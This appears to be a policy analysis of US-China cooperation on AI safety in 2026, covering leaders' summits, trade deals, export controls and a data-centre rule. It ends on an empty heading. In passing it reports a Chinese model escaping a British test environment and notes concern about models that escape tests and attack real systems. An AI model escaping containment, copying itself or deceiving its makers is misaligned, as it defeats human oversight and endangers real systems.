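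China has also begun to turn this concern into rules for its companies. In May three government bodies told developers of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, to improve their ability to detect and stop improper behaviour. Regulators are drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

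Xi said at a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should always remain under human control, and repeated the point at the White House on 24 September, but he did not commit China to anything specific. A US official said that these remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology (Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026)). The US official's statement is better evidence of that concern than a Chinese official's would be, because American officials have little to gain by flattering Beijing on this point.

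Trump has been much more dismissive. In September he phoned Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he also said critics of AI were helping people who did not want it to succeed, possibly including China. On the morning of Xi's White House speech he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Prosecutors can punish a company after it breaks the law, but they do not test its models beforehand. Two days later Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

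In November, Trump stopped objecting to AI safeguards in principle, as long as the United States kept its lead. After Democrats won the midterm elections, he told *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails," and said he was open to working with Democrats on them. But he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reported. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he told Fox News that both leaders wanted reasonable AI rules for safety, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and Xi want moderate AI rules*.

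Trump justified the condition by wrongly claiming that China has no guardrails. Chinese regulators have issued rules, though one can reasonably doubt how strictly they enforce them against a leading company. American companies, by contrast, were working under a voluntary White House accord from September that had no formal means of enforcement.

### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

Beijing did not welcome proposals to slow AI down, though a government that feared losing control of it might be expected to. On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, said they agreed. Two days later Guo dismissed such calls as fear-mongering.

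In a fuller answer on 15 September, Guo said that the pace of AI made it more important to adjust regulation and strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control", and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). Beijing accepted that the danger exists but objected to the remedy and to who had proposed it. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, says that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. Chinese policymakers mostly think standards and state supervision can keep AI in check, so they see less reason to stop developing it.

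State media went further. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, *China Daily* called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared it to a club that wrote its rules before announcing the guest list. *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook". The charge had some basis because Amodei has also argued that the United States should keep its lead and tighten controls on exporting advanced AI technology to China, as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* noted. A Chinese official who read both arguments could easily conclude that the slowdown was meant mainly for China.

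Some of China's leading scientists reject a slowdown too. Gao Wen, who directs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". He wanted regulators to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a South China Morning Post report.

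### Falling behind

The two governments are closest in outlook on the risk of falling behind the other, and each one's fear increases the other's. Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead. After the Beijing summit, Trump said Xi had described the two countries as "fighting for it", with everyone else far behind (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi*). In November, Trump argued that if the United States did not have the technology, China would, which would put Americans at "an unbelievable disadvantage".

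Chinese officials express their fears about AI differently. The TC260 framework promises to give development and security equal weight, but the same passage calls promoting AI innovation the first priority. The framework also lists export controls as an AI risk, saying that certain countries use technological monopolies and unilateral measures to cut others off from chips, software, tools and services. Few American officials would call the loss of a supplier an AI safety problem, but the framework includes it in the same chapter as models that invent facts and attackers who tamper with training data.

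Part of the explanation is linguistic. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and the October 2025 Track 2 group warned that it does not exactly match what Americans mean by "AI security". Americans use that phrase mainly for weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. A Chinese official can naturally list a chip embargo under *anquan* as well.

But Beijing also objects on principle, arguing that a country cannot fairly ask others to help govern a technology while denying them the means to build it. Sixteen Chinese scientific societies made a similar case in April 2026, when they opposed "technological hegemony" and "academic barriers" in AI. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* reports that, weeks earlier, several Chinese scientific organisations had boycotted NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, for refusing papers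 from certain Chinese scholars because of US sanctions. The Fudan scholars call the chip trade the most easily verified test of whether both sides are sincere in their AI dialogue. American negotiators have kept chips out of that dialogue, so the two delegations start out disagreeing about what to discuss.

### What scientists and scholars have agreed

Scientists from the two countries have gone further than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS, bring together senior researchers from China and the West, among them the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Their four statements became more specific over time:

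- Oxford, 2023: participants called for global action on AI safety.
- Beijing, 2024: they proposed red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers about any of this.
- Venice, 2024: they called AI safety a "global public good" and said that developers should have to show their governments that a system will not cross such lines.
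- Shanghai, July 2025: they warned about AI systems whose aims differ from those of the people who build them, and again urged governments to cooperate. No later statement was on the group's list in March 2026.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes the Venice proposals, which included an international body that could set standards and eventually use verification to enforce them, for instance by letting only countries that comply into each other's markets. No government has accepted anything close to this.

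The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has done slower and more practical work since 2019. It has produced research reports by each side and three reports on AI terminology, so that Chinese and American participants understand each other's terms. The October 2025 group asked for official talks on testing methods that would work in both countries. It also asked for a high-level dialogue on loss of control over AI that would include leading laboratories and be protected from disputes between the governments.

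These agreements overstate how far experts as a whole agree, because people who attend such meetings usually favour cooperation already. In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with strong cyber abilities and to keep a register of serious incidents. But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, did not sign. He argues that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and do not show a threat to human survival, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

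### Have officials taken anything from the scientists?

There are signs, but no proof, that scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) influenced Chinese regulators. China's first AI safety framework appeared about six months after the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, and its warning about AI that copies itself and seeks power closely matches two of the scientists' red lines. But these ideas were common by 2024, so the regulators could have found them in published research.

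On the American side, Bessent proposed exchanging testing methods about a year after the Track 2 group requested talks on them. He made the proposal in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which had co-hosted the group, so he or his staff probably knew of the idea. But American companies and other researchers had also been promoting it.

The clearest example of advice that officials did not take concerns terminology. Brookings and Tsinghua had spent years clarifying terms, yet the two governments announced an incident channel in September without defining "incident" and could not agree on what to call AI.

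Governments may have different priorities from scientists. Before the United Nations held a global dialogue on AI in the summer of 2026, it collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. The American representative, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

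### Real concern or useful language?

Both governments may sincerely worry about AI but worry more about losing to the other. Or officials may talk about safety because it helps them compete. American officials may use such talk to set the world's rules for AI, and Chinese officials may use it to discredit export controls.

The best evidence that each government's fears are sincere is what it has done at home. The US Treasury's work with American banks does nothing to hold China back, and China's rules on AI agents burden Chinese developers. The June order on Mythos is less clear evidence, because it lost an American company business but also kept a powerful tool from foreigners.

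Officials' statements about each other fit the competitive reading better. Bessent said in May that the United States would put "U.S. values" into its AI practices and "roll those out to the world". Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has written that safety agreements should probably constrain China's AI development while placing only modest constraints on American capabilities. Chen warned about American models by name, although a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had escaped a British test environment the month before.

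Both governments probably do worry about AI risks but care more about winning. Their domestic rules and repairs are better evidence of concern than their accusations against each other, because rules and repairs take money and effort while accusations take almost none. But neither government has yet had to choose between safety and a serious loss of advantage.

Evidence that either government had given up an advantage to reduce an AI risk would help to settle whether they fear the same ones. For example, Washington could tell Beijing about dangerous flaws that American models find in software that Chinese hospitals and banks use, even though American spies might want to exploit them. Beijing could stop a leading Chinese company from publishing a model's weights after the model failed a cyber test, or enforce its new agent standard even if that delayed an important release.

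A change in which country leads in AI would also help show why each government wants safeguards. Bessent thinks Beijing wants them because it is behind. If he is right, Chinese interest should fade as the gap closes, and American interest should grow. If both governments are worried about the technology itself, their interest should persist whichever of them is ahead.

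## Why do leaders' summits settle trade more readily than AI?

Trump and Xi's meetings in 2026 produced trade agreements with dollar values, tonnages, product lists and expiry dates. The AI agreements from the same meetings contain little more than a plan to keep talking and an incident channel, with no definition of what counts as an incident. Trade is easier to settle partly because of what the two sides are exchanging and partly because officials have spent longer preparing the agreements. Even trade is not fully settled, since by the end of November neither government had lowered a tariff under the year's main trade arrangement.

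### The trade results of 2026

The year's talks built on a truce reached in Busan in October 2025, when the two presidents suspended some of the tariffs and export restrictions their countries had imposed on each other. The White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), also lists Chinese promises to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl and to effectively lift controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

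In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to create the Board of Trade, which manages trade in goods that neither government considers sensitive, and a Board of Investment. China also approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year through 2028, on top of the soybeans it promised to buy in 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

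Greer had suggested the Board of Trade in March, comparing it to a plug adapter between two incompatible economic systems. Reuters' *Trump, Xi to weigh tariff cuts on $30 billion of imports* (2026) noted that Washington had stopped demanding that China change its state-directed economy and was seeking numerical targets instead. So before the summit began, the Americans had already dropped the hardest subject of earlier trade talks.

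The Washington summit in September added lists of goods for tariff cuts, a coal purchase and a two-month extension of the truce.

| Result | Size | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Board of Trade | Non-sensitive goods | First met on 13 November, by video |
| Tariff cuts | $30 billion of goods each way | Lists published, but no cuts in force |
| Coal | At least 10 million tonnes a year in 2027 and 2028 | Not yet due |
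| Soybeans | 25 million tonnes | On course in September, according to Bessent |
| Other farm goods | $17 billion a year, with a smaller target for 2026 | Purchases heading for a seven-year low |
| Aircraft | 200 Boeing planes | Approved by China in May |
| Truce | Two more months | Expires on 10 January 2027 |

The "30-for-30" tariff arrangement is the most detailed of these. The American list has 77 product lines and the Chinese list has 1,619, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China "30-for-30" Tariff Lists Are Out, But Rates And Timing Are Not* (2026). Washington would cut tariffs on toys, toasters, bed linen and children's car seats, and Beijing would cut them on corn, wheat, meat, fish, timber, cosmetics and medical devices. China's Commerce Ministry said tariffs on about 90 per cent of the goods would fall to most-favoured-nation rates, the ordinary rates between World Trade Organization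 members, according to China Daily's *Sino-US trade gets reciprocal tariff cut boost* (2026).

Negotiators valued the lists using 2024 trade figures, so the arrangement probably covers less trade now than its name suggests. American imports of Chinese toys, the largest item on the US list, fell from $14.4 billion in 2024 to $9.8 billion in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *China, US pledge tariff cuts on $60 bil. of goods* (2026).

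### What remained unfinished after Shenzhen

Washington and Beijing have promised only to "consider" the listed goods for lower tariffs. They have set no rates or dates, and each must first complete its own legal procedures. The Board of Trade discussed the cuts on 13 November but announced no agreement, and on 30 November Chinese officials were still describing the cuts as yet to come.

The farm purchases now depend on the tariff cuts. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". Two weeks earlier, Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson Huang Ling had said China would expand its purchases "only on the condition" that both sides carry out the tariff arrangement (Financial Express' *China, US discuss $30 billion in reciprocal tariff cuts*). Meanwhile, Chinese purchases of American farm goods other than soybeans were heading for their lowest level in seven years,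 according to Reuters' *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting* (2026).

On 25 November, six days after the Shenzhen summit, Washington proposed new tariffs on many countries, including a 20 per cent rate for China that it warned could double. Beijing said it might take "necessary measures". Greer said that the tariffs fell within China's understanding of the talks and that Washington was offering exemptions on around $30 billion of goods, according to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026). If those are the goods on the September list, part of the American concession will be an exemption from a tariff that did not exist when the two sides made the deal.

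The supply of rare earths also remained unresolved. China agreed in May to address American concerns about shortages, but the two sides were still working on them in September. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, had predicted in May that aircraft and farm purchases would be comparatively straightforward but that minerals would be "the real test case".

### Counting, matching and withdrawing concessions

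Customs officers in both countries record what crosses the border, so each government can estimate what a tariff cut is worth and ask for one of equal value. A rough measure is enough. By Greer's count, China's list covers about 30 per cent of American exports to China, while $30 billion is about 7 per cent of the roughly $440 billion of goods that Americans imported from China in 2024. The two sides could still call the exchange equal because they had agreed to count in dollars.

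A government can also take a trade concession back, so neither side has to trust the other for long. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three minerals used in semiconductors and military equipment. It suspended the ban after the Busan truce, and on 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension, but only until 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Greer calls extensions of the truce "compliance periods", in which Washington checks whether China is keeping its promises (Asianet Newsable's *Jamieson Greer Says US-China Trade Enters 'Managed' Phase*).

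These features helped the two sides extend the truce, but they also help explain why so little has followed. Each government can measure what it is owed and hold back its own part, so China is waiting for tariff cuts before it buys more crops. Bessent, likewise, told He Lifeng in November that further progress "depends on concrete results". China's Commerce Ministry wants both countries to cut tariffs simultaneously, which would mean neither had to go first.

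Trade concessions can be compared by their dollar value, but AI concessions have no common unit. Nobody can say how many Chinese safety tests would be a fair return for one American warning about a software flaw. Computing power can be counted and might serve as a unit, but neither government has proposed exchanging limits on it in the AI dialogue. Information also cannot be taken back. If Washington described a frontier model's abilities and the dialogue then collapsed, Beijing would still have that information. This problem applies mainly to disclosure, since either government could stop following a common rule or answering calls on the incident channel.

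### Farmers and the two-level game

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the American political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with foreign governments while also dealing with groups at home whose support they need, whether or not there is a formal vote. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win enough support at home a "win-set".

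Suppose American farm groups would accept any deal in which China buys at least $10 billion of crops, and Chinese officials could defend any deal costing up to $20 billion. The two win-sets overlap between $10 billion and $20 billion, so a deal is possible and the negotiators only have to settle on a figure. If the farm groups insisted on $25 billion, the win-sets would not overlap and no deal would be possible. A large win-set therefore makes agreement more likely, but it can also weaken a negotiator, because a rival who knows that the other side's voters would accept almost any deal can hold out for better terms.

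Farmers enlarge the American win-set, the range of deals that can win approval at home, because they know what they want, have organisations that ask for it, and live in states that matter to Trump's party. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said that a farm deal was relatively easy to advance and could help Trump at home after the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections. Chinese officials had groups to satisfy too. Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close communication on board of trade arrangements* (2026) reported that in July the Commerce Ministry was asking companies, business associations and local governments for their views on the tariff cuts.

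This explanation does not fully account for soybeans. They are the biggest American farm export to China, and their growers have a national association, yet Beijing left all but seed soybeans off its list. The association said that China's 10 per cent retaliatory tariff would keep purchases under the control of state-directed companies. Beijing probably wants that control so that it can buy more when relations are good and less when they are not. Organised farmers can get their crop onto a president's agenda, but doing so also shows a rival government where pressure would hurt.

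The benefits of AI safety are spread much more thinly than those of trade deals. If an incident channel prevents a crisis, almost everyone gains, but nobody can easily tell that they did. The burden would fall on a few AI companies and on security agencies that prefer to keep secrets. Some beneficiaries are organised, notably the banks that the Treasury helped after Anthropic announced Mythos, but they have not campaigned for an agreement with Beijing as soybean growers have campaigned for sales.

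American opinion may be changing. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI after a series of technology outages led him to replace the White House's cyber director, KJZZ reported, and after midterm voters from both parties opposed unchecked growth in data centres. But much of the anger over data centres is about noise and pollution, which an agreement with China would not address.

### Teams that prepare the meeting

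Bessent and He spent three hours in Incheon, South Korea, on 13 May, preparing economic proposals for the presidents to discuss in Beijing. The summit left most of the work unfinished. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said afterwards that working-level teams still had to discuss the details of the trade and investment boards (Bloomberg, *Trump, Xi to Set Up Trade and Investment Boards, China Says*, 2026). Trade economist Simon Evenett looked for official documents defining the Board of Trade's remit or procedures and found none (*The Missing Deliverable*, 2026). It was also unclear whether the $30 billion covered imports in one direction or both.

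The teams then had four months to fill the gap. American officials asked for public comments, Chinese officials consulted companies, and both sides worked through tariff codes. By 27 September they had product lists and written procedures. The deputies to Bessent, Greer and He must meet at least once a quarter, and an agriculture working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade* (2026).

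The board's two-page procedures are far from thorough. They give it the task of optimising trade without saying what that means. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *The U.S. and China created a new 'Trade Board'* (2026) criticises them for also not specifying who sets the agenda, how the two sides make decisions or who judges whether either has kept an agreement.

Even so, the AI dialogue had nothing comparable by November, though in May it had been about as undefined as the Board of Trade. Staffing probably explains much of the difference. Trade ministries employ people who already know tariff codes and have dealt with their counterparts for years. The two governments have far fewer officials who can compare tests of frontier models, and those officials have had little practice negotiating with each other.

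### Keeping to goods that are not sensitive

A government that worries about relative gains may refuse a deal that would benefit both countries if it thinks its rival would benefit more, especially if the rival could turn its gains into military strength. Trade in goods such as toasters and sorghum raises little concern of this kind, because neither country's army grows stronger if Chinese toy factories gain slightly more from "30-for-30" than American farmers do.

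Negotiators were careful about which goods they included. The American entry for toys excludes any that connect by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, Ethernet or radio, presumably because a connected toy could collect data or give an attacker a way into a home network. Greer kept advanced semiconductors out of the trade talks altogether, calling them the "crown jewels" of American technology.

The two governments have found shortages of rare earths much harder to deal with than trade in toys or meat, even though negotiators can count rare earths in tonnes, American manufacturers want them badly, and the same officials discuss both rare earths and farm goods. China's control of the supply gave it much of its leverage in the trade war of 2025. This suggests that a good's sensitivity matters more than how easily negotiators can measure it.

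Trade negotiators can set aside sensitive goods and still have $60 billion of business to discuss. The sensitive part of AI is much harder to set aside, because the ability that makes a model useful to a company's programmers can also make it useful to another country's hackers. General safety practice is the closest AI equivalent to non-sensitive goods, which is probably why Bessent has proposed starting there.

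### What a leader can announce at once

A president can announce an aircraft purchase before the aircraft are built. Xi can ask state-owned companies to buy coal, and Trump can change many tariffs without a vote in Congress. Bessent announced the truce extension in a Fox News interview, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

This explains less of the difference than it seems to. Trump announced joint AI guardrails just as quickly, and the two governments announced the incident channel the day after the leaders' talks. Carrying out an announcement is slow in both fields. American law has constrained even tariffs. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the administration had to find replacements for earlier tariffs after a court ruling on its emergency powers, and it was investigating Chinese labour practices and industrial overcapacity as a basis for new ones while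 it set up the Board of Trade.

Summits settle trade more readily largely because leaders have more direct control over tariffs than over what AI companies disclose. An American president can order customs officers to collect a lower duty on toys from a given date. He has no comparable power to make private companies share what they know about their models with China, and he would first have to decide what information to ask for. Xi has more power over Chinese companies, but he may be reluctant to reveal their weaknesses, and Washington might not believe what he ordered them to disclose.

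### Trade officials in charge of AI

Because Bessent and He were chosen to lead the AI talks, those talks could use the working channel the two men had already built for trade. Both also handle tariffs, so each has some reason to keep the other willing to talk.

The Treasury may also suit a cautious opening with China. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Cory Combs of Trivium China notes that the department puts national security first but is less quick than other agencies to dismiss the economic benefits of Chinese investment. He was writing about the Board of Investment, where Bessent will influence which technologies count as sensitive, but the same outlook could make the Treasury more willing to share low-risk information about AI safety.

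But these officials have limited time for AI. The September consultations in which they discussed it also covered the truce, soybeans, minerals and tariffs, and the Shenzhen summit lasted about an hour. Negotiators who have to choose between finishing a coal purchase and defining an AI incident have good political reasons to choose the purchase, especially since they can finish it without understanding AI.

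A trade dispute could also stop the AI talks. Beijing has suspended a technical dialogue over a separate grievance before. In May 2014, China withdrew from a working group on cyber issues after the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. If the truce ended on 10 January, Bessent and He would be managing the dispute, and the AI dialogue has no other channel through which to continue. The incident channel would be most valuable at such a time, which is a strong reason to give it its own staff.

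### Phase One: countable promises also fail

On 15 January 2020, during Trump's first term, the two countries signed the Phase One trade agreement. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over the next two years than at the 2017 rate. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research institute, found from trade data that China bought about 58 per cent of the total it had promised. Its purchases didn't even reach the level from before the trade war, so it bought none of the additional $200 billion.

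Farm goods came closest, at about 83 per cent of their target, while energy reached less than half. The pandemic disrupted trade from the first weeks of the agreement, and Boeing could not deliver its 737 MAX aircraft for much of the period. But the targets were also very ambitious, and China kept many of its retaliatory tariffs, which made private companies less likely to help meet the targets.

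Unlike the AI agreements, Phase One set targets by year and type of product, and it allowed a government with a complaint to take it to ministers and eventually suspend its own obligations. China missed its targets, but Washington never used that power to punish the shortfall. The targets therefore made the shortfall measurable but did not make either government act. Something similar may be happening in 2026, with soybean purchases on course and purchases of other farm goods well short.

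Promises about AI are still harder to check than promises about trade. Bown could use public data and arithmetic to show how far China had fallen short. If one government broke a promise to keep AI under human control, outsiders might never find out, and the two sides could disagree about whether it had broken the promise.

### The 2015 accord on commercial cyber theft

Leaders can also reach a security agreement at a summit. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in Washington that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for national security, such as the theft of more than 20 million people's personnel records from the US government, which American officials had recently blamed on Chinese hackers.

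FireEye, an American security company, published the best-known evidence on what followed. It tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. In February 2013 it counted about 60 networks that these groups had broken into, and by May 2016 fewer than 10. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military, public exposure of the hackers and American legal action had all contributed.

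But CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the accord, the first a day after the presidents spoke. By 2018 the US Trade Representative and a senior National Security Agency official were accusing China of violating the accord. Security companies also knew only of intrusions that they or their customers detected, so some of the fall may have been due to hackers becoming more careful. The accord probably reinforced a decline that had already begun, then had less effect as relations worsened.

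The agreement nevertheless achieved more than a statement of good intentions, for reasons that had little to do with the summit. Washington had been preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and let Beijing know before Xi's visit. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks that September, so the presidents announced what officials had already negotiated. The victims were American companies, which were organised and had a clear interest in the result. They could also look for violations in their own networks, so Washington did not have to rely on Chinese reports.

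This case suggests that summits can settle some security matters as well as trade. A security promise can work for a time if it forbids a specific act, the victims can detect a breach, and the violator would face consequences. A general promise to keep humans in control of AI meets none of these conditions. The 2025 Track 2 proposal that neither government attack the other's AI data centres would meet at least the first two, although investigators may struggle to prove who was responsible for an attack.

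### Do repeated summits build habits of cooperation?

Defenders of the summits say critics expect the wrong thing from them. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in DigiChina after the Beijing summit that two days of talks were never going to resolve the structural problems between the two countries. Defenders see summits as useful because they give officials a deadline and set up bodies that keep working afterward. Trivium China argued that the Board of Trade could resolve disputes quietly, without the presidents having to meet each time. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, thought regular negotiations might not create trust but could stop either government from breaking the truce on a whim. Chen adds that easy agreements can build confidence for harder ones.

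Events in late November offer some support for this. China called Washington's new chip rules a violation of the leaders' understandings, but the presidents still met, the agriculture working group held its first session, and Beijing extended its suspension of the minerals ban. Dan Wang of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, said the tariff proposal of 25 November did not surprise Beijing because such measures had become a pattern before major leaders' meetings. She did not expect it to derail relations. She also thought Xi wanted stability before the Communist Party congress in October 2027, so the calm may be due as much to that timing as to any habit of cooperation.

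Earlier US-China dialogues lasted only as long as leaders wanted them. Under Obama, the Strategic and Economic Dialogue brought together large teams from both governments every year from 2009 to 2016. Trump replaced it in 2017 with several smaller dialogues, including an economic one that met once, in July, and then lapsed as the trade dispute grew. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That is reassuring about the next two years but gives little indication of what will happen after Trump leaves office.

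Progress on trade also does not automatically carry over to AI. A deal for cheap coal or more soybeans could improve the mood at a meeting, but officials would not learn from it how to compare model tests or decide when to report an incident. Those skills would come from regular work by specialists. The Board of Trade's deputies have to meet every quarter whether or not the presidents do, and the two governments could put the AI dialogue on the same schedule without another summit.

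## Do chip controls and accusations of theft rule out cooperation?

Chip controls and accusations of theft have not ruled out cooperation so far. The two governments kept talking about AI in the autumn of 2026, even as Washington sanctioned Chinese companies, removed a Chinese developer's products from government computers and made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad. But the controls limit what officials can usefully discuss, because a Chinese company that explains how it built a model may show Washington where to tighten them next.

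### What the chip controls cover

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Suppliers need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to sell China any chip that exceeds set performance limits, and the bureau widened the rules in 2023 and 2024. On 31 May 2026, two weeks after the Beijing summit, the bureau confirmed that the rules also apply to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

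Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from the generation before its Blackwell line, is a partial exception to the chip controls. Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and the next month the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licences case by case. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) lists the main conditions. Sellers must show that the exports will not reduce supply to American customers, buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The rule in the Federal Register also caps shipments to China at half of what the seller ships to American users.

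By November, Washington had allowed limited H200 shipments. Chinese companies still could not buy Blackwell chips, though Trump suggested that month that they might be able to in two or three years, once the chips were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

In June 2026 Washington also restricted access to finished models, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' use of Mythos and Fable 5. The order probably had little direct effect on Chinese developers, because Anthropic did not sell its models in China. But it applied to allies too, and it showed that Washington could cut the rest of the world off from an American model at short notice. That gives other countries a reason to prefer Chinese models that they can download and keep.

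### The data-centre rule of 16 November

Export controls originally applied to chips that crossed a border. A Chinese developer that could not import Blackwell chips could still rent time on them in a country such as Malaysia and train a model over the internet. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that such rentals would supply about 24 per cent of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026. About three-quarters of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

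The bureau released a rule against this practice on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes two main requirements:

- Suppliers anywhere in the world need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies.
- Suppliers need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient is American. The United Arab Emirates has a separate requirement, with an exception for companies that Washington has approved in advance.

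An American cloud company can still send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a country licence, as long as it reports the shipments. But a worldwide limit on serving Chinese customers also applies to that data centre.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Leading American companies train their models on tens of thousands of chips, so a Chinese developer could rent enough for experiments without triggering the rule, but not enough for a frontier model. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked sites. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, which probably helps TikTok's parent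 company, which uses data centres in Malaysia.

The rule can also apply to chips that data centres installed before it took effect. Some operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and the bureau will judge each request separately. The rule tightened access to chips but formally repealed a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of closed models, which neither administration had enforced.

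Unnamed people familiar with two leading Chinese developers expect the rule to delay new models, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). One said Zhipu, also called Z.ai, might not release GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. Another said Moonshot's major releases could come more than a year apart, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing. GLM-5.5 was due in November, so the rule, which took effect on 19 November, can explain only part of its delay. Moonshot has been looking for data centres in Europe, but the worldwide limit applies there too.

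Much depends on how well Chinese chips can train AI models. Paul Triolo told VOA that Zhipu and DeepSeek were working with Huawei to train models on its processors, while Moonshot and Alibaba relied more heavily on Nvidia chips abroad. He called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware could sustain long training runs.

### China's threat and its minerals

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November. It accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and third countries, and said it would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

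Minerals gave China an obvious way to retaliate. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip rules, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It added controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and expanded them that October, then paused the ban and the October measures after the Busan summit.

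Beijing could have retaliated by letting the pause on the mineral ban expire as scheduled on 27 November 2026, eight days after the data-centre rule took effect. Instead, it extended the pause to 27 January. The short extension lets it threaten to restore the ban soon after the trade truce runs out on 10 January.

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, said that even with the extension, exporters of these minerals still need licences and China still prohibits sales to American military users, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Each country thus allows some sales of a strategic good to the other's civilian industry and can stop them quickly.

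### Which accusations of theft are established?

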